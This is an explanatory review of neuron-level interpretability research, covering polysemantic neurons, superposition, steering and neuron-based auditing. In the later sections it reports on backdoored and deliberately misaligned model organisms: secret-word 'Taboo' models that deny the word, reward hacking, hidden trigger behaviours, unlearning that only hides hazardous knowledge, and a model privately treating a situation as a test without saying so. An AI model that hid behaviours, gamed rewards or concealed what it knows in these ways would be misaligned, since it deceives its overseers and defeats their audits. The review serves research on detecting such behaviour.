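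His team constrained the program to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what lowers the unit's value as well as what raises it. Pointed fox faces, flames, the wedge-shaped fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat raise it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. Cammarata concludes that the unit detects V shapes, which some cat faces and some cars happen to have.

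The flames and the water jets are the strongest part of this evidence, because the old description gives no reason to expect them. As with the unit that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" but that responded to sports fields in general, a list of familiar nouns missed a simple common property. Establishing the new label, however, would require measuring how many V-shaped images activate the unit and how many of the images that activate it contain a V, at weak activations as well as strong ones.

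Geometric labels are also risky because almost every picture contains something pointed or round. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random directions in BERT. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe similar results across the field, with standard methods producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scanner and the usual statistics seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against a stated alternative. For unit 4e:55, the alternative could be a random mixture of channels from the same layer. If people can find a neat shape for that mixture just as easily, the V shape means little.

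The second famous example is a circuit from *Zoom In*, where a car detector feeds a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. After tracing gradients and ablating parts of the circuit, his team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera. 高 adds that the signal from these neurons then goes to both the car and dog classification circuits.

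Evidence from connections suits this question well because the original claim was about what later layers do with the signal. The circuit in that claim was also, as far as Cammarata knows, the only published one of its kind. Losing it removes one reason to believe in superposition, but others remain, such as Gurnee and colleagues' three "social security" neurons, which come from a language model and don't depend on InceptionV1.

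SAE researchers also have evidence from InceptionV1, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. But according to 高, Cammarata found that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the neurons. Both results could be true, because an SAE might separate a few neurons well and still produce broad features on average.

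### Recursive generalization

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. He explains this by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

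Superposition groups things because they rarely interfere, while recursive generalization groups them because a chain of similarities connects them. But a long enough chain can connect almost anything. 高 retells an example in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. The explanation would be worth very little if someone had seen only the flowers and the broccoli and then invented the steps between them.

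Watching a neuron during training is better evidence, because the steps then have to appear in order. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them spread into neighbouring territory. Predicting a neuron's next offshoot before it appears would be a stricter test.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls each side a *pole*. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, the OpenAI project that described every neuron in GPT-2 XL found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken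 and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric. The models, tools and standards all changed between these studies, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. A "Trump" neuron is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with him, and a "Titanic" neuron is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. The researcher must choose whether to count these as one job or several. Some apparent second jobs were errors by the tool. For example, the Titanic neuron often activates when the word "boat" is about to appear, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata warns readers not to rely too heavily on the figure, and included it mainly because early readers wanted a rough number.

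The word "clean" combines four claims that could be true or false separately. A model is *sparse* if only a few of its neurons matter for any one token. A neuron is *describable* if a short text predicts its activity, and has *one job* if its effects all serve one function. An account of a model in terms of neurons is *complete* if it leaves out nothing important. A neuron that responds to three unrelated words is easy to describe but has three jobs, and a model could have perfectly describable neurons but use too many at once for anyone to follow.

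### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire's technical paper, by Tigges and colleagues, tests the first three claims. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check of his essay. The model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons in every layer. The chosen groups contain 4,096 neurons. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

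If the loss is normally 2 nats per token, a rise of 2.9% brings it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token falls by about 6% of its value. The researchers also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. So the strong activations that earlier methods used to label neurons are also, at least on average, the ones that affect the model most.

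All of this comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the test round and applied it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, and 36 × 21.5/37.9 is about 20, so the number it needs for each token is about twenty times as high. The number rose in every family of dense models (those without a router):

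| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models therefore have a smaller share of active neurons but more active neurons to explain. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons, on the order of 100, for their verb agreement circuit. That circuit only has to preserve one choice, such as "is" or "are", while inneratom-ai's neurons have to preserve all the predictions in ordinary text. inneratom-ai's test also ranks neurons by how active they are rather than by their effect on the output, so a better ranking might need fewer.

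inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% that Goodfire kept looks low partly because of what the count left out. The model has a shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it raises the share to about 18%. That figure implies a shared expert of about 512 neurons, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 0.18. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

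Routers can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sends mostly punctuation to one expert, any neuron in that expert will seem to respond mostly to punctuation, because it receives little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into clusters with a standard algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The problem may be smaller in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, but inneratom-ai has not run this check there.

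### Whether descriptions predict activity

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is easy to distinguish from text that activates a neuron, as the neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" illustrated. Using random text for comparison also makes 95% accuracy sound more useful than it may be for finding rare events. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be active.

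In the second, harder test, the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description, as in Bills and colleagues' ablation score. Ablating the neuron had raised the model's loss, and the predicted activations reversed 73% of the part of that increase that could be reversed. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be reversed, the predicted activations would reverse about 0.058. The test covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions fit weak activations.

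In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions merely summarised the texts they came from. But an agent can succeed even with a description that is much too broad, by filling a passage with the right trigger.

The writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on which texts the researchers use. One aim of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour before anybody has seen it, so the important inputs are the unusual ones. Explaining familiar text adds little if a person could predict the model's behaviour just as well by reading the prompt. testingthewaters would like to see tests on these kinds of input:

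- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The objection has a precedent, since neuron 221 in BERT seemed to be about songs in one dataset and historical events in another. Goodfire's artificial texts only partly answer it because, although they go beyond the corpus, agents wrote them to activate a neuron whose description they already had. A researcher studying a jailbreak starts with the text instead, and has to find out which neurons it activates and whether their usual descriptions still apply.

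### Sorting a neuron's jobs by circuit

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's computations, whereas PRISM groups the texts that activate it. For a given activation, they trace which earlier components drove it and which later components used the neuron's output. They call this small circuit around the neuron a *subcircuit*. They then cluster the subcircuits and call each cluster a *mode*.

This method groups texts into modes by the neuron's inputs and effects, regardless of how similar the texts are. Most neurons had either one mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had only a few modes. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare "tornado" mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

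The number of modes depends on how finely the algorithm clusters, just as the number of concepts depends on how finely a person divides them. The study therefore uses random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, as baselines. This is the right kind of control because a mixture combines the roles of all its neurons, so if neurons are natural units, they should have fewer and clearer modes than mixtures do. If mixtures had equally few and clear modes, the small number found for neurons would be a product of the clustering.

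### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, consider three old objections to interpreting networks by their neurons: that one neuron is active on many unrelated inputs, that a concept's representation changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They approach all three by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream.

Reading an output vector directly through the matrix that produces the logits leaves out what later layers do with it. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*, which includes their typical response. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement as a series of small nudges. The researcher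 nudges the residual stream at some layer ℓ and records how the stream moves at the final layer. The average response over many positions and prompts is a matrix, *J*ℓ. The score of each token for a vector *v* is then

scores = *U* *J*ℓ *v*

where *U* is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits.

If a stream has only two axes and the logit of "John" depends only on the second, a neuron that adds (1, 0) has no direct effect on that logit. But if later layers usually add 0.5 to the second axis for each 1 added to the first, *J*ℓ turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), and "John" gets a score of 0.5.

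Because *J*ℓ is an average, it can be wrong about a particular prompt. If later layers responded positively in half of all contexts and negatively in the other half, the effects would cancel and the neuron would seem to do nothing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version clusters the activations at each layer, computes a matrix for each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

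Shone and Dunlap's main example is the "John" neuron, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is a typical polysemantic neuron when judged by its inputs, which include questions about a password-cracking program and a Gospel, but its output simply adds "John" in both cases.

Because this neuron acts through negative activations, the sign of its effect is easy to get wrong. Suppose the gate product is 3 and the up product is −2. SiLU turns the 3 into 2.86, and multiplying by −2 gives an activation of −5.72. If the J-lens gives the output vector a score of −0.2 for "John", the neuron adds −5.72 × −0.2, or about 1.1, to that score. A researcher who read the vector without checking the sign of the activation would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

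Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than the claim that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative still adds only one at a time. The "John" neuron also contributes a single concept only if the word itself counts as the concept, since the hacker's tool and the evangelist have little else in common. Ait Hou and Hwa warned against mistaking a shared word for two concepts packed together, and here the shared word is the reason a neuron that looks mixed can be counted as having one concept.

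The J-lens can detect only effects that favour some tokens over others. It would probably detect little from neurons that regulate the model's confidence or turn an attention head off, even though ablation shows that these neurons matter.

The second objection was that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, so a vector that meant "John" in layer 28 could mean something else in layer 15. To address this, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing what earlier layers wrote. The consistency also lets researchers compare neurons from different layers without first working out how to translate between them.

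They largely accept the third objection. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, because the model recalls facts through several paths. This fits the earlier evidence on knowledge neurons, where zeroing about four neurons lowered the probability of an answer by only 29%. But the neurons on those paths generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person may be able to read how a model recalls a fact even if they can't remove the fact by changing a handful of neurons. The "John" neuron supplies a word that both answers need, but it stores neither the program nor the Gospel, and other parts of the model have to determine when to use the word.

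### What a full account would need

The sharpest reactions to Cammarata's essay concerned how much of a model anyone can now explain. Newsroom America summarised two of them in its October 2026 report on the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public unrealistic expectations.

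Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with one recognisable job, while Hilton's 0.01% is a guess at how much of the whole computation anyone understands, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. Accurate labels for the six neurons that put a vowel after "an" would not have shown that one of them produces most of the effect, or that the others can replace it. Even a small unexplained share can also be a large number of poles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 917,504 poles, two for each of its 458,752 neurons, so if 3% could not be explained, about 27,500 would remain.

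An average loss can also hide important gaps, which could include a rare harmful behaviour. Suppose removing the weaker activations ruins a behaviour that affects one token in 10,000, and raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats, far too little to notice within a rise of 2.9%.

SAE researchers have seen this problem in their own method. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction at a single layer usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. He argued that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, though small changes look harmless on an ordinary scale. Leo Gao, who works on SAEs, basically agreed, but added that reconstruction is only one measure of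 quality. He proposed that researchers also measure how well they can explain when each feature is active.

Both standards apply to neurons too. Reading neurons directly has the advantage of no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model. That advantage shrinks when the researcher drops weak activations or replaces strong ones with predictions from a description, since each step introduces error. Goodfire's 2.9% and the effect of simulating many neurons at once instead of one would both be easier to judge if they were also expressed as lost training compute.

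Superposition may also occur in some parts of a transformer and not in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, at least for a well-trained model that uses most of its capacity. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components, in which the MLP blocks had fewer working components than neurons. If she is right, people could read MLP blocks neuron by neuron but would still need learned directions for the stream that connects them.

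Linsefors also addresses how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without using superposition. Facts might share neurons, as the two Johns do. If a model had 100 neurons for each of three attributes, those 300 neurons could distinguish a million combinations, even though each neuron would represent only one value of one attribute.

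## Using neurons to detect, steer and audit behaviour

An incomplete account of a model can be useful if it helps catch harmful text, change the model's behaviour or find out what it was secretly trained to do. Interpretability teams increasingly choose their work by this standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One of his reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss more problems.

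Shone and Dunlap's second paper tests how well a model's own neurons can be used to detect, steer and audit its behaviour. The usual tools, such as probes and SAEs, need training, but neurons (here, the hidden values of MLP blocks) are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the J-lens, which estimates the words a neuron makes more likely. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to do this.

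The method needs no task-specific training, but someone must first produce the neuron descriptions, and an agent that picks neurons for "harmful text" relies on a lot of prior knowledge about harmful text. The method saves work over many searches because they can all use the same descriptions, while a probe needs new examples for each search.

### Detecting harmful text

A researcher can use a neuron as a detector by running a text through the model and flagging it if the neuron's activation passes a threshold. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons.

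This order makes sense. A keyword search misses a threat that avoids the listed words, and it flags a news story that contains them. A neuron can take context into account, but a classifier can also use one neuron to correct another. Suppose one neuron responds to violence and another to journalism:

| Text | Violence neuron | Journalism neuron | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| a threat | 4 | 0 | 4 |
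| a news story about an attack | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The news story scores higher than the threat on the violence neuron alone. A classifier trained on enough labelled examples can learn to subtract the second neuron's activation, which puts the threat first.

Supervised methods, which are trained on labels, also tend to outperform SAE features, as Kantamneni and colleagues found for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Goodfire, whose researchers argue for reading neurons directly, chose trained probes to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that these probes can detect in real time.

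Neurons are therefore most attractive where labelled examples are scarce, for instance when a new kind of misuse has just appeared. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are most precise for a neuron's strongest activations, so a high activation threshold selects the texts for which the description is most reliable but misses those that activate the neuron weakly.

### Steering with an output vector

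*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs so that it behaves differently. A researcher can steer with a neuron by adding its output vector *w* to the residual stream:

new stream = old stream + *c* × *w*

where the researcher chooses the strength *c*. This is different from amplifying the neuron. Suppose its activation is 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Doubling the activation gives 6 and 0, so nothing changes at the second token. Adding 4*w* at both tokens has the same immediate effect as activations of 7 and 4. Steering therefore applies the vector even where the context would have left the neuron off.

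Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do, although training usually gave an advantage in detection. The steering result fits the earlier finding that changing one neuron could make Llama answer with a state instead of its capital.

Work on SAEs shows how much steering depends on choosing the right unit. Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common finetuning method.

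LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and trains a small addition:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,096 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. The resulting change to the weights is still fitted to a particular purpose, so it is a demanding standard to compare a single SAE feature against.

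The original SAE result thus reflected the choice of features as well as their quality. The same caution applies to neurons, because Shone and Dunlap selected theirs using information about what a neuron adds to the output. If someone compared those neurons with SAE features chosen only by the texts that activate them, the neurons could score higher because of how they were selected, even if the features were equally good for steering.

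Steering can also produce striking behaviour that reveals little about a neuron's normal role. The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* project pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. It set the strength to

*c* = ± α × *r* / ‖*w*‖

where *r* is the median length of the residual stream at that layer, ‖*w*‖ is the length of the output vector and α is between 0.5 and 1.25. At the highest setting, the push is 1.25 times as long as a typical stream. If it is at right angles to the stream, the original content makes up only 1/√(1 + 1.25²), or 62%, of the new length. Normalisation then shrinks the stream back, so later layers receive the original content at about 62% of its usual strength.

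In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing neuron 271 in layer 7 up made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." That neuron might promote words about disease, which the model then fits into an answer about itself, without having anything to do with identity. The project used only this one prompt. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when prompts were just grouped differently for processing. The clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in a rerun with three different groupings.

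A good detector can also be useless for steering. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A *backdoor* is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for a probe to detect such models. This direction worked no better than random ones, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the model.

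Suppose, for example, that two values in a layer are both 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, but the next layer uses only the first. A probe on the second value detects the trigger perfectly. Changing that value from 1 to 0 stops the probe from detecting the trigger, but the backdoor still works. Antverg and Belinkov's distinction between the information neurons carry and the information a model uses therefore matters in practice.

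Harabor and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the trigger itself, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. They also found that steering can damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests do not detect.

### Auditing finetuned models

Many people publish finetuned versions of open models, and a version may have learned something its publisher doesn't mention. Finetuning keeps the network's layout, so an auditor can directly compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model.

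Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind trained behaviours in *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw in order to study it. Some of these models had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that search the weights for such behaviours.

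Researchers found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which explains why existing descriptions of those neurons can help an auditor. If a neuron that promotes words about cooking changes its activity after finetuning, the auditor has a reason to ask the model about food. If finetuning had given the neuron an entirely new function, the old description would mislead the auditor.

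凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes the researchers' blind test. They used 68 LoRA adapters, 63 from public sources and five they trained themselves. Fifty-eight had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean controls. The hidden behaviours included believing false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward and assuming the user's gender. Models in the "Taboo" group, named after the party game, gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and denied it even when someone guessed correctly.

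Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor without being told what any model had learned. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set:

| Tools | Hidden behaviour correctly identified |
|---|---|
| the model's outputs | 40% |
| outputs, and steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

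Neuron readings added 14 points, or about 24 more correct audits out of 174. Steering along the directions of change added more, 21 points, and requires no knowledge of individual neurons. The neuron readings were added last, so these figures don't measure how much they would have helped without steering. Across all 68 models, the auditor with neuron readings did better on 31 and worse on one, presumably compared with the auditor that had only outputs.

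Auditing only a model's outputs can miss behaviour that the prompts don't trigger. With one adapter, the model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of what each model had been trained to do. It might be lenient towards its own style of reasoning, but that would probably affect all three sets of tools similarly and so matter less when comparing them.

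The 75% covers only models with hidden behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor wrongly flags clean models. Ten clean adapters are too few to measure this well. Even if the auditor wrongly flagged 26% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten. Someone who checks thousands of public models, most of them harmless, needs a much more precise estimate.

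Trained tools can also help auditors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a vector from the residual stream in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The second model can rebuild the vector more accurately when the description preserves more of its information. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method also found cases where the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

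Reading neurons doesn't require training two extra models, but the two approaches were evaluated on different tests, so their results don't show which is better. A description of the activations could, in principle, also reveal a tendency that was present before finetuning, which a comparison with a base model would miss because it can find only what finetuning changed.

### Knowledge that training hides

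Shone and Dunlap also examined public models whose developers had used "unlearning" methods to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Comparing neurons before and after unlearning helped to show that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Their first paper suggests why truly removing a fact is hard. According to 凤凰网, 15 of its 18 test facts required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges. The remaining neurons still carried enough information for a plausible guess. One neuron can also serve unrelated facts, as the "John" neuron does, so deleting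 neurons to remove a hazardous fact could damage the model's recall of harmless facts.

### Hallucination neurons and safety neurons

A set of neurons can be useful for detecting and controlling a behaviour even if the behaviour is not stored in them. The best example is research on *hallucination*, the production of plausible but false statements. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict when it would hallucinate, including in situations unlike those used to find them. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, that would be at most about 460 neurons.

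Interventions linked these neurons to *over-compliance*, a tendency to go along with a request when the model should not. This suggests one cause of hallucination, since an over-compliant model may answer a question when it should instead state that it lacks the information. The neurons were already predictive in the base models, so they seem to arise in pretraining. An auditor who looked only for differences between a finetuned model and its base could easily miss them.

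*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested these claims on several models and datasets. The detection results replicated, with larger advantages than in the original study. In tests with 500 samples and five random seeds, suppressing the neurons also changed accuracy significantly more than suppressing random ones. But the results did not support the stronger claim that only these neurons encode the behaviour.

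The doubt comes from the selection method, a probe with an L1 penalty. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, but A's activations are slightly larger. The probe can make the same prediction with a smaller weight on A than on B, so the penalty drives B's weight to zero. On another dataset B's activations might be larger and the probe would pick B, so two researchers could report different hallucination neurons in the same model.

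In the new tests, the probe picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, which ones it picked depended partly on the subject, and no neuron was selected for all three question-answering datasets. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the detector works in new situations, because neurons chosen on one dataset can make useful predictions on another even if a new search would choose different ones.

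"Safety neurons" raise a similar problem on a larger scale. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that patching the activations of about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of a model's safety performance without affecting its general ability. It also used these findings to detect unsafe outputs before the model generated them. But 5% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would be about 23,000, and knowing that they work together doesn't explain how they recognise a dangerous request or produce a refusal. The neurons most important for safety also overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, though safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns.

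### When the inputs change

A neuron can be a useful signal without anyone understanding its mechanism, and this matters most on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a neuron labelled "harmful requests" actually responds to blunt wording. In the researcher's test set, 90% of the harmful requests are blunt and so are 10% of the harmless ones. The neuron therefore catches 90% of the harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the label looks sound. If users learn to phrase harmful requests politely, so that only 20% of them are blunt, the neuron catches only 20%, even though it still responds to text in the same way.

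A trained classifier can fail in the same way if it has learned to rely on wording. More examples of the same kind won't reveal the fault in either case. A better check would vary wording and harm separately, with polite harmful requests and blunt harmless ones, to see which the detector follows. Researchers can do this only for differences they think of. The inputs that concern testingthewaters, such as jailbreaks and patterns a model learns from the prompt, are difficult partly because nobody can list in advance all the ways they will differ from familiar text.
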